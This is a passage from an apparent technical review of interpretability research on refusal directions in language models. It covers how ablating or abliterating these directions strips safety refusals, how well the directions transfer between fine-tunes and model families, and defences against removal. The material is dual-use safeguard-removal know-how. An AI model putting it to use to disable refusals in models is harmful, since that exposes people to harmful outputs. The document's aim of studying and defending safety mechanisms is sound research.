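| | Nothing | 0.891 | 2.43 | 64% | 65% |
| | Example answers | 0.827 | 2.51 | 100% | 6% |
| | Matching the official model | 0.995 | 2.79 | 98% | 71% |
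| | Both | 0.992 | 2.76 | 95% | 54% |

A larger rotation of the refusal direction doesn't mean a greater loss of refusal. In both families, training on example answers rotated the direction further than training on the tasks alone, yet the models trained on example answers refused almost everything.

The length of the gap tracks refusal a little better, since the model trained only on the tasks had the shortest gap and the lowest refusal rate in each family. But the differences in length are too small to explain the differences in refusal. On Llama, the gap shrank by 12 percent and refusal fell to 64 percent with the tasks alone, while the gap shrank by 9 percent and refusal rose to 100 percent with example answers.

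Combining the two measurements doesn't help predict refusal either. Multiplying the cosine by the length gives roughly the part of the gap that still lies along the official direction. On Llama, this is about 2.17 for the model trained only on the tasks and 2.08 for the one that learned from example answers, but the second model refused more.

The Llama model trained only on the tasks is the closest of these to an ordinary community fine-tune, and it looks favourable for transfer. It lost about a third of its refusals, but the rest depended on its own direction nearly as much as before. That direction has a cosine of 0.891 with the official one, which implies that ablating the official direction would leave about 21 percent of the signal, compared with 46 percent for Mistral. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ablated only each model's own direction, so these predictions remain untested.

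Little can be learned from a fine-tune that rarely refuses, such as the Mistral model trained only on the tasks. It refused 15 percent of the 60 requests, or about nine. The figure of −29 percent means that refusals increased after ablation, but only by two or three requests. When the researchers repeated one task order with three random seeds, the average was −26 percent with a standard deviation of 36 points, which is compatible with no effect.

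Llama trained on the same three tasks in six different orders gave harmful answers to between 19.6 and 52.1 percent of HarmBench requests, depending on the order. Knowing which datasets a fine-tune was trained on therefore isn't enough to predict how much refusal it has lost.

### Whether the later layers still respond

A model can stop refusing while it still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. Afterwards, attacks succeeded on 97 to 98 percent of a set of harmful cybersecurity requests. Simple classifiers could still separate harmful from harmless requests using the models' activations. In the late layers, they scored above 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

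This shows that the distinction had not disappeared, but it doesn't show that the later layers had stopped responding. Tian and colleagues trained new classifiers for each fine-tuned model, so the classifiers could fit a rotated direction or set a new threshold if all the activations had shifted.

The kind of training may determine which change occurs. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) compared two fine-tuning attacks and found that one weakened the harmfulness signal in the later layers, while the other shifted activations at right angles to the harmfulness direction. That second shift should leave the activations' component along the harmfulness direction unchanged.

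Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, provide the most direct evidence on whether children still respond to a parent's direction. They studied five public fine-tunes for medicine, law and finance, three from Llama 2 7B Chat and two from Gemma 2 9B Instruct. In each, they changed the weights so that one layer wrote more strongly along the parent's direction when it processed harmful requests. The table gives the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a request:

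| Fine-tune | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 31% | 6% |
| Llama 2, law | 66% | 43% |
| Llama 2, finance | 62% | 47% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 36% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 66% | 1% |

Refusals of ordinary harmless instructions rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, so the edit didn't make the models refuse everything. At least in the Gemma fine-tunes, the later layers evidently still responded to the parent's refusal direction. But the researchers tuned the edit for each model and strengthened the direction rather than ablating it.

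Chhabra and colleagues also tested both the parent's direction and the child's own on the medical Llama model, using a simpler version of the edit. The parent's direction lowered the success rate from 31 to 4 percent, while the child's own lowered it only to 25 percent. This doesn't show that the parent's direction describes the child's refusal better, because the standard selection procedure took the two directions from different tokens. The parent's came from the last token of the prompt, where the model produces the first word of its answer, and the child's came from four tokens earlier. At the last token, the edit along the parent's direction distinguished harmful from harmless requests much more clearly.

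The best layer or token position changed in all five fine-tunes. In the medical Gemma model, for example, the best layer went from 31 to 21. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado kept the layer and position fixed, so, as they acknowledge, they may have missed a more effective direction in the Llama model whose refusals mostly survived ablation.

The medical Llama model had also lost signal, with little sign that rotation was the cause. Its harmful and harmless activations were less distinct along the parent's direction, its own direction and a third extracted from separate prompts. The layer that Chhabra and colleagues examined wrote about a quarter less along the parent's and the medical model's directions than it did in the parent model. Almost none of this loss came from changes to that layer's weights, so earlier layers must have been passing on a weaker signal.

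### Following several directions at once

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) tracks a refusal cone instead of a single vector. A cone contains every weighted sum of several perpendicular directions with no negative weights. The paper measures the cone's drift as 1 minus the average cosine between the best-matching directions in the spaces spanned by the old and new cones.

Measuring the drift between cones can give a different answer from a single cosine. Suppose the parent's cone is built from (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a child's main refusal direction moves from the first vector to the second. The cosine between the parent's and child's main directions falls to 0, but if the child's cone still spans the same plane, the cone's drift is 0, meaning the plane has not changed. Ablating the parent's main direction in the child would then fail, but ablating the whole plane would still work.

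Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with ReFT, a method that learns small edits to the activations and leaves the model's weights frozen. They measured how well activations on harmful requests aligned with the original cone's span, and how large their component within it was:

| Checkpoint | Alignment with original cone | Component within it | Cone drift | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
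| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 11% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 41% |
| 1,000, with RefusalGuard | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 12% |

As in Du, Fan and colleagues' experiments, the drift was fastest at the start, with the cone moving about as far in the first 100 steps as in the last 300. For each harmful request, the signal also became more concentrated in one direction, and the largest direction's average share rose from 31 to 53 percent. All of these measurements worsened together, so the experiment can't show which change weakened refusal. The replay experiments suggest that the close relationship between drift and attack success might not hold under training that teaches refusal.

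RefusalGuard penalises only the part of each learned edit that lies within the original cone's span, so fine-tuning can still change the model in other directions. A stronger penalty brought attack success back to the original 7 percent but lowered the score on ordinary tasks from 0.781 to 0.749.

The reported protection was larger in comparisons with ordinary low-rank adapters. After training on ten harmful examples, attacks from the AdvBench benchmark succeeded on 70.5 percent of requests with an adapter and 0.9 percent with RefusalGuard. After training on harmless mathematics problems, the figures were 36.0 and 3.5 percent. These comparisons change both the training method and the penalty, so the fall from 41 to 12 percent in the table is a better estimate of the penalty's own effect.

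The harmfulness ratings are also less encouraging than the success rates. After training on the ten harmful examples with RefusalGuard, 21 percent of the Llama model's answers to AdvBench requests received a rating at or near the top of the harmfulness scale, even though fewer than 1 percent counted as successful attacks. Asif and Amiri don't explain the discrepancy. The figure for the adapter version was 67 percent, so RefusalGuard still helped, but probably preserved less safety than the success rate suggests.

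### A possible cost of preventing drift

A defence that keeps a child's refusal direction close to its parent's should also keep the parent's direction effective in the child. This is an inference, because neither Du, Fan and colleagues nor Asif and Amiri compared the effects of ablating the parent's direction in protected and unprotected models.

The replay experiments make the inference plausible. When Llama learned to match the official model's outputs, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.995 with the official one, and ablating it removed 71 percent of refusals. Because the two directions are almost identical, ablating the official one should remove nearly as many. The same training also protected the model well against accidental loss of refusal. Its rate of harmful answers to HarmBench requests stayed at 4.9 percent, compared with 38.3 percent after training on the tasks alone.

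These defences therefore guard against accidental loss of refusal during fine-tuning, but the protected fine-tunes may still be vulnerable to the same ablation as the official model. Training under random ablation, as in DeepRefusal, instead makes refusal less dependent on the official model's refusal direction.

Training on example refusals also made Llama less dependent on its extracted direction, but the model then refused 24.9 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, compared with 4.8 percent for the official model. Combining example answers with training it to match the official model lowered this to 10.5 percent, but ablating the resulting model's own direction then removed 54 percent of its refusals, compared with 6 percent for the model trained on example answers alone.

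## Refusals that the transferred direction misses

Even if fine-tuning leaves the official model's refusal direction unchanged, using it can fail to stop some of a fine-tune's refusals, because the fine-tune may also refuse by other means. For example, it might decide to refuse in its written reasoning, or decline for reasons other than safety. In such cases, a direction computed from the fine-tune itself may work no better than the official one.

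### Reasoning models

An ordinary chat model has to refuse or comply from the first words of its answer, but a reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which can change whether it refuses.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured this effect in four models. DeepSeek made two of them by training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Math 7B on about 800,000 outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The third, Qwen3 8B, also learned from a larger model. OpenAI trained the fourth, gpt-oss-20b, to reason about the company's safety policies.

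For each request, the researchers generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain, then scored the answers from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). In the DeepSeek Llama model, scores for the same request had an average standard deviation of 0.21, compared with 0.11 among answers that followed the same chain of thought. The end of the prompt therefore doesn't fully determine whether the model refuses.

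Sometimes the first sentence of the reasoning was enough to change the score. For one request about identity theft, the average score was 0.98 after an opening that treated the task as a puzzle and 0 after one that noted someone was asking for help. The same sentences had similar effects in the DeepSeek Qwen model. The two models have unrelated base models, so a refusal direction couldn't simply transfer between them, but both may have learned to respond this way from their teacher model's text.

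Yamaguchi and colleagues then extracted two refusal directions from each model, one at the end of the prompt and one averaged over the chain of thought. They ablated each on 487 requests and looked separately at 24 that all four models had consistently refused:

| Model | Requests refused before | After end-of-prompt ablation | After chain-of-thought ablation | Score on the 24, end-of-prompt | Score on the 24, chain-of-thought |
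|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Llama 8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek Qwen 7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Both directions removed most refusals, but they were less effective on requests the models had consistently refused. The two directions differed most in the DeepSeek Llama model, where the end-of-prompt direction missed most of the consistent refusals that the chain-of-thought direction removed. For gpt-oss-20b, the end-of-prompt score mostly reflects damage to the model, because about 40 percent of its responses to the 24 requests never finished and counted as 0. Nearly all the others complied.

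The DeepSeek Llama model is also the distilled model that scored only 0.568 in Xu and Sheng's comparison. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe it as a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 8B, not the Instruct version, so it and the official model probably share a base model. If its own end-of-prompt direction misses many firm refusals, the official model's direction, which also comes from the end of the prompt, would probably miss them too.

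The directions from the two positions generally had low cosine similarity, which the researchers take as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal. The ablation results are better evidence of this, because the averages also include differences in wording between chains of thought that lead to refusal and those that lead to compliance.

Ablation also did more damage than it did in the chat models of 2024. Removing the chain-of-thought direction lowered most scores on three tests of harmless reasoning, typically by 5 to 30 percent of their original values. The tests covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks.

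Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the effect of the reasoning text from that of the activations in the same DeepSeek Llama model. Steering the activations reversed 39 percent of refusals with the original chain of thought in place and 70 percent with it removed. When the model wrote a new chain of thought under steering, 94 percent of refusals reversed. The new text alone kept 48 percent of this effect after the steering stopped.

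A permanent weight edit also acts while the model writes its reasoning, so the 94 percent result is closer to what abliteration does. Ablation can still work on a model that writes out its reasoning. The greater risk for a transfer is that the official chat model's direction doesn't match the one that affects refusal during the reasoning.

### Tool use

Models can also act through tools, such as functions that retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade. *Behavior Beyond Text* compares refusals in conversation with tool use on matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Fixed rules checked each tool call for forbidden actions. Even without ablation, the models made unsafe calls on 10 to 52 percent of the harmful requests they had refused in conversation.

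The researchers then ablated each model's own direction:

| Model | Refusal in conversation, before → after | Unsafe tool calls, before → after | Cosine between conversation and tool directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R 7B | 68% → 33% | 12.0% → 18.0% | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B | 49% → 33% | 32.5% → 35.0% | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% → 59% | 45.0% → 36.0% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% → 94% | 46.0% → 23.5% | 0.74 |
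| Gemma 3 27B | 66% → 100% | 13.0% → 0.0% | 0.80 |

Ablating the original direction in Gemma made much of its text degenerate, so the conversation result comes from an adjusted direction. The tool result comes from the original direction, and its fall to zero reflects broken output.

The increases in refusal for Qwen and Gemma are weak evidence that these models refuse by other means, because the directions may have been poor. The researchers chose the layer with the largest gap between harmful and harmless activations, not the one where ablation worked best. Only Command-R's direction passed Arditi and colleagues' test for side effects on harmless requests, and ablation worked best on Command-R. In a control test on Llama, removing the direction of the average activation, which isn't specific to refusal, lowered refusal from 69 to 34 percent, while removing the supposed refusal direction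 lowered it only to 62 percent.

In tool use, the direction affected whether a model acted more than whether its actions were safe. Ablation halved Qwen's unsafe calls, mainly because Qwen called tools on 37 percent of harmful requests instead of 59 percent. Of the calls it still made, 64 percent were unsafe.

The researchers also tried restoring the refusal signal in tool use to its level in the matching conversation. This reversed 13 percent of Llama's unsafe calls and 20 to 34 percent of those made by Mistral, Qwen and Command-R. It reversed 90 percent of Gemma's, though Gemma had made few. In most reversals, the model made no call rather than a safe one.

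The conversation and tool directions from the same Llama model had a cosine similarity of only 0.21. Some of this difference may come from wording, since the tool prompts included explicit requests for particular tools. But an official direction that removes a fine-tune's refusals in conversation could still have a different effect when the fine-tune works as an agent. A transfer test for agents therefore needs to score their actions as well as their text.

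### Different reasons for refusing

A model may decline a request because it is harmful or because the model doesn't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared these two kinds of refusal in Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each, they studied the official instruct model and a fine-tune they had trained on both.

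They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something the model can't know, such as a fictional person, another asks for something unsafe, and the other two are answerable versions of these. Subtracting the activations for each answerable version from those for its matched prompt gives a knowledge direction and a safety direction that reflect little difference in topic or wording.

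The safety and knowledge directions had a cosine of 0.71 to 0.79 in the official models and 0.70 to 0.75 in their fine-tunes. Under the 1 − c² rule, ablating the safety direction would leave 37 to 51 percent of the knowledge signal. These percentages are probably low, because Son and colleagues took each cosine from the layer where the directions were most similar.

The overlap was also uneven. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals from the activations was right about 80 to 86 percent of the time on knowledge refusals. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was right only 58 to 63 percent of the time on safety refusals, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The parts specific to each kind of refusal separated sharply only in the last layers. Son and colleagues propose that a shared mechanism first determines that the model will refuse, and the model then adds the grounds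 for refusing.

In the behavioural tests, adding the directions generally increased refusal, most strongly in the Llama child and least in the Gemma one. Adding only the part specific to one kind of refusal also changed the reason the model gave. Neither direction was ablated, so it is unknown whether removing the safety direction would reduce admissions of ignorance. If it did, a fine-tune might become more willing to invent facts. Otherwise, a judge that looks for phrases of inability could mistake the remaining admissions for safety refusals and underestimate how well the direction transfers.

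Other kinds of refusal overlap less. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself in Gemma 2 9B Instruct. The two directions had a cosine of 0.25, so ablating one should leave about 94 percent of the other's signal. In the experiments, ablating each direction mainly reduced its own kind of refusal. A community fine-tune that also declines to talk about itself could therefore keep doing so even if the official direction for harmful requests transfers successfully.

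### Several directions for the same refusal

Even refusals of harmful requests may involve more than one direction. A refusal subspace is like the refusal cone described earlier, except that its directions can also be combined with negative weights. Ablating the subspace removes an activation's components along every direction in it.

Suppose that a child inherited the direction (1, 0, 0) from the official model and learned another, (0, 1, 0), during fine-tuning. A harmful request produces the activation (5, 5, 2). Ablating the inherited direction gives (0, 5, 2), which leaves the learned signal intact, while ablating the subspace gives (0, 0, 2). Whether the model still refuses after the first edit depends on how its later layers use the two signals:

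| When the later layers trigger refusal | Before ablation | Inherited direction ablated | Subspace ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of the signals exceeds 7 | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Either signal exceeds 3 | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |

A transfer will therefore fail only if the learned direction can trigger refusal without the inherited one. Finding several refusal directions in a model doesn't establish this, but grimjim's distillation hypothesis about SuperNova-Lite requires it.

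*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports refusal cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Every direction in such a cone affects refusal. But when Coalson and Hong (2026) ablated a single direction in four ordinary models in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, harmful requests succeeded far more often. They conclude that any additional directions in these models don't work as backups. An ordinary fine-tune may therefore have a multi-dimensional refusal subspace and still be vulnerable to ablation of the official direction.

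### Models designed to resist ablation

Developers can deliberately train a model to have backup refusal directions. Coalson and Hong find a direction that controls refusal, ablate it during training, and teach the model to refuse without it. They then repeat the process with the next direction, keeping all the earlier ones ablated. DeepRefusal, described earlier, also trains under ablation but doesn't build up a set of directions in this way.

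Models trained with refusal directions ablated had several directions that could each cause refusal. Across six kinds of jailbreak prompt, attacks succeeded 1.6 percent of the time on average, and the models still answered 88.5 percent of harmless prompts. These main results are for prompts, not weight edits. But the first direction ablated in training comes from the original model, so a fine-tune trained this way should keep refusing when someone applies that direction to it.

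Labunets also suggests why varied refusal openings make ablation less effective. If most training refusals start with the same words, the training updates concentrate in a small subspace, while more varied openings can spread them over more dimensions.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trains models on extended refusals, which spread the refusal signal over more tokens. Abliteration lowered the original models' refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points, but all the models with extended-refusal training still refused more than 90 percent of harmful requests. However, none of them stayed fully coherent after abliteration, while the original models did. Refusal had apparently become more entangled with their general abilities, so abliteration damaged both.

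Another approach is to hide the refusal direction, which *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) does with a single weight edit and no further training. The edit makes the matrices that write the refusal signal write small random vectors, called aliases, instead. It then adjusts the matrices that read the residual stream so that they respond to the aliases roughly as they did to the original signal. The model should behave as before, but the usual comparison of harmful and harmless activations picks up less of a signal.

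Truong extracted a new direction from each protected model and abliterated it:

| Model | Refusal score before abliteration | Refusal score after abliteration | GSM8K before abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 10.03 | 5.69 | 70.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, with aliases | 10.24 | 7.85 | 68.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 7.12 | −16.01 | 56.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, with aliases | 7.20 | −1.31 | 33.6% |

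The aliases reduced the loss of refusal by about 45 percent on Llama and 63 percent on Gemma. The scores aren't refusal rates, so they don't show how many harmful requests the abliterated models would answer. Truong reports that attacks succeeded on only 1 percent of HarmBench requests with the aliases in place. The rate was 2 percent for the original models, so these figures probably describe the models before abliteration. On Gemma, the protection lowered the school mathematics score by more than a third.

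The original model's direction would probably work poorly on a protected copy, whose matrices write much less along it. But if the original weights are public, an attacker can abliterate those instead, so Truong intends the method for developers who haven't yet released their model. Fine-tunes of a protected release would inherit the aliases, but further training, which Truong didn't test, could disturb the match between the matrices that write them and those that read them.

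Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, compared aliases with six other defences on eight models, using four kinds of weight edit and one prompting attack. Their own method, INSEP, had the best average score on a combined measure of safety and usefulness. It trains a model to keep refusing while making harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the refusal direction. The training reduces

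(difference between the two means)² / (sum of the two variances)

where the means and variances describe the activations' components along the direction. In the first worked example of this reference, the means were 6.4 and 1.4 and both variances were 0.36, which gives about 35. A value near zero would mean that the two groups overlap almost completely, so the model would have to use some other signal to refuse.

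Young found that refusal had not become uniformly harder to remove in newer official releases. Whether it was harder depended on which two releases were compared, the removal method and the search budget.

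## What transfer shows about shared safety geometry

A refusal direction often works unchanged in a related model but hardly ever in an unrelated one. The evidence partly supports the explanation that related models inherit a shared representation of refusal. They inherit the same internal coordinates, and fine-tunes of an instruct model often keep much of its refusal direction. But fine-tunes of a base model seem to inherit only a faint version of that direction, and unrelated models may represent refusal in much the same way in different coordinates.

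The argument for a shared representation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A parent's direction often works unchanged in its relatives.
2. Directions from unrelated models do not line up.
3. Therefore, relatives share a representation of refusal that they inherited from common weights.

Premise 1 is true if "often" doesn't mean "always". Transferred directions worked as well as native ones between the sibling models that Chang and colleagues studied. In the fine-tunes that Xie and colleagues studied, they worked nearly as well for most Llama 3 and Gemma models but poorly for Llama 2 models. Premise 2 is also true, but it lends the conclusion little support because models with different coordinates would have unrelated directions anyway. The conclusion also combines two things a model could inherit, the coordinates and the refusal signal itself.

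### What a base model passes on

Siblings have only their base model in common, so any refusal direction they inherit must already be there.

Arditi and colleagues found that an instruct model's direction already separates harmful from harmless requests in its base model. *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024) transferred directions from chat models to base models. Without intervention, the base versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 90 percent for their chat versions. In Qwen and Gemma, adding the chat model's direction made the base model refuse more, and ablating it removed most of the base model's refusals.

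Yet directions extracted separately from a base model and its instruct model can be very different. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found a cosine of only 0.155 between them in OLMo-3 7B. This is above chance, since 95 percent of comparison directions with similar statistical properties scored below 0.070. Noise doesn't explain why the cosine is so low, because directions from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly within each model. The base model's direction also didn't move towards the instruct model's late in pretraining, as the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints.

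These results are compatible because the instruct direction can separate harmful from harmless requests even when the cosine is low. Suppose the average activations for the two kinds of request are 10 units apart in the base model. At a cosine of 0.155, they are 1.55 units apart along the instruct direction. If individual requests vary by only 0.5 units along it, the two groups are about three standard deviations apart and barely overlap. Variation this small is plausible because Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3's instruct direction lies where activations vary very little, although that measurement comes from the instruct model.

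A low cosine can also make transfer work in one direction and fail in the other. Suppose that the later layers of both models respond only to the second coordinate of an activation. A harmful request shifts the base model's activation by (6, 1), where the 6 reflects its topic, and the instruct model's by (0, 5). These shifts have a cosine of 0.16. The table shows how much of the refusal signal each ablation leaves:

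| Model | Before ablation | Instruct direction ablated | Base direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Instruct | 5 | 0 | 4.9 |

The instruct direction works on both models because it contains only what the later layers respond to. The base direction works on the base model because it covers the whole shift, but it mostly represents the topic, so it does almost nothing to the instruct model. In Du and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B, the instruct direction worked on the base model, while the base direction had a transfer ratio of only 0.11 on the instruct model.

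This explanation works only if the topic matters much less in the instruct model's activations, and some evidence suggests that it does. Reblitz-Richardson found that in four chat models, activations just before the answer begins varied in only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than at tokens within the request. But the low cosine comes from OLMo-3 and the transfer results come from Gemma, so the explanation still needs to be tested within one model.

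In Gemma and Qwen, instruction training may mostly strengthen a signal that the base model already uses. In LLaMA 1, however, ablating either direction hardly affected the base model, and the base direction failed on Vicuna, a chat model derived from LLaMA 1. LLaMA 1's training data predate ChatGPT, whereas newer base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot answers in their training text. Such answers can't be necessary for every refusal, because Pythia 12B, whose training text also predates ChatGPT, refused 13 percent of harmful requests, according to *Base LLMs Refuse Too*. But Pythia and LLaMA 1 often wrote nonsense, which makes their refusals hard to interpret.

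Labunets found that ablating the OLMo 2 1B base model's own refusal direction had a negligible effect, but that the model had a working direction after supervised fine-tuning. The base model rarely refused, so the ablation had little refusal to remove.

Sibling models may therefore develop matching directions without inheriting a fully formed one from their base model. The siblings studied by Chang and colleagues reached an average cosine of 0.947 after separate safety training. If their base models resembled OLMo-3's, most of that similarity must have come from training the same weights on the same data. The cosine was only 0.72 to 0.8 in the late layers of the Gemma siblings studied by Nguyen and colleagues, which differed in their form of training.

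### Shared weights or shared data

Models fine-tuned from the same base also share what that base learned from its pretraining data, so their similarity could come from the data rather than from the particular weights. Chang and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing models from several pretraining runs on the same data.

The ablation tests described earlier were a small part of this study. The main experiment used 25 pretraining datasets, with three separate runs on each. The researchers gave every resulting base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each prompt, they calculated the share of answers that weren't refusals, then measured how strongly these shares correlated between models, correcting for sampling noise:

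| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run, pretraining data and safety data | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data and safety data | 0.811 |
| Safety data only | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the pretraining data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same across all 25 datasets. Data mattered more for how often a model failed to refuse, accounting for about half of the variation between models.

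Even repeating a run didn't recreate the same weaknesses. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same initial weights and data order, so only hardware, software and small numerical differences could change the result. Models from the original run and its repeats had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for separate runs on this dataset than to the 0.985 for models built on a single run. Evidently, models must descend from the same trained weights, not just the same recipe, to share weaknesses that closely.

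The experiment also shows that models can behave similarly without having similar refusal directions. The refusals of models from separate runs on the same data matched fairly well, but their refusal directions had an average cosine of −0.021. Some of this match is unsurprising, because every model tends to refuse the plainest requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks. When Chang and colleagues took prompts that combine a known jailbreak with a known request and subtracted the general strength of both the jailbreak and the request, the advantage of sharing a pretraining run grew from 0.210 to 0.525, so a shared run matters most for weaknesses peculiar to a model.

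All of these comparisons used the same safety data. When Chang and colleagues retrained three of the base models on other public safety data, models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data correlated at only 0.558. Changing the safety data made more difference than changing the run. Much of the drop may reflect familiarity with particular prompts. The original safety data included training examples from WildJailbreak, and the correlation was 0.390 on that benchmark's test prompts, compared with 0.821 on the other jailbreak prompts.

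The 0.984 figure and the transfer ratios near 1 from the same study are best cases, because an official instruct model and a community fine-tune of the same family usually have different safety data.

Small differences between base models can also stay hidden until later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six branches of one pretraining run that differed only in their final data. All six refused at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning, but their rates diverged after the same preference training. The branch that had seen safety data at the end of pretraining then refused harmful requests most consistently. The experiment measured behaviour rather than refusal directions, but it is a reason to doubt that two base models are interchangeable when their first fine-tunes look alike.

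### The same concept in different coordinates

Suppose model B is a copy of model A in which every activation is rotated from (x, y) to (−y, x), with the later layers adjusted so that the two models behave identically. If A's refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), as in the first worked example, B's is (−0.8, 0.6). These directions are perpendicular, so ablating A's direction in B would remove none of the refusal signal. Applying the same rotation to A's direction first would make the transfer perfect.

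Researchers can estimate a rotation R by running the same prompts through both models and choosing the R that makes

sum of |R h_A − h_B|²

as small as possible. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it can turn one model's activation space but can't stretch it to fit the other's.

Chang and colleagues tested transfer between their separate pretraining runs, with and without a fitted rotation. The average transfer ratio rose from 0.003 without rotation to 0.903 with it, while a rotation fitted to mismatched prompts gave only 0.043. Results varied across the 12 targets, and one reached only 0.427. About half of the activations used to fit the rotation came from chat-template tokens, which are the same in every prompt. Without those tokens, the rotation for one group of models aligned the two directions with cosines of only 0.12 to 0.30, instead of 0.92 to 0.96. In that group, transfer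 may therefore depend more on how the models process the template than on a general match between their representations.

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tested models that have much less in common. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are transformers, while Falcon-Mamba and Falcon3-Mamba carry information between tokens in a recurrent state instead of using attention. The researchers first fitted a linear map between each pair of models, which is more flexible than a rotation, and used it to convert the refusal direction. The table gives the share of harmful requests that produced unsafe answers, with transfer ratios calculated from these figures:

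| Source → target | No ablation | Native direction | Transferred direction | Random direction | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% | 0.84 |
| Mistral → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 0.84 |
| Llama → Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% | 0.61 |
| Falcon-Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% | 1.59 |
| Falcon-Mamba → Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% | 1.43 |
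| Falcon3-Mamba → Llama | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% | 1.08 |

The random directions went through the same maps and had almost no effect, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the results. Weak native directions would explain the ratios above 1. Llama's own direction produced unsafe answers to only half of the requests, while Du and colleagues' native direction removed nearly all of the official Llama 3.1 8B model's refusals.

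Success with a flexible map is also less surprising than it looks. If a linear map W converts the source model's activations into the target's accurately, it converts their averages too:

W × (harmful mean − harmless mean in the source) ≈ harmful mean − harmless mean in the target

The right-hand side is the target's native direction, so any map that fits harmful and harmless prompts well will produce something close to it, even if the models represent other concepts quite differently.

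Bosco and Srinivasan recognised that a flexible map could construct the target's direction, so they repeated the test with a rotation. Llama's rotated direction raised unsafe answers from Falcon-Mamba to 44.0 percent, slightly more than the 41.5 percent from Falcon-Mamba's own direction. A rotation is a stricter test, but in 4,096 dimensions it still has about 8.4 million adjustable parameters, so it can match one prominent difference between two sets of prompts without matching much else.

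The best evidence that the models share more than this comes from detecting harmful requests. Bosco and Srinivasan held out one category of request at a time and compared Falcon-Mamba's own harm detector with one transferred from Llama. The same categories were hard for both detectors, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99 across eight categories. This would be hard to explain if the rotation had only matched a general difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

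The results were weaker on some other architectures. On RWKV-6, a recurrent model, the rotated direction raised unsafe answers from 3.0 to 54.7 percent, but a random direction also raised them to 32.3 percent. On Zamba2, which combines attention with a recurrent state, intervening at one type of block raised unsafe answers from 8.9 to 93.3 percent, while intervening at the other raised them only to 16.7 percent.

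In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) described each direction by its similarity to a model's activations on 300 fixed prompts, called anchors. This makes directions comparable between models of different widths without fitting a map between them. Directions for the same behaviour had an average cosine of 0.79 across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models, but the average with Gemma was 0.19. These averages cover ten behaviours, including refusal, and are probably optimistic because Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise the similarity between families. They also built a refusal direction for Mistral from the other families, which they added and subtracted but didn't ablate. Refusal was 22 to 46 percentage points higher when they added the direction than when they subtracted it, depending on the benchmark.

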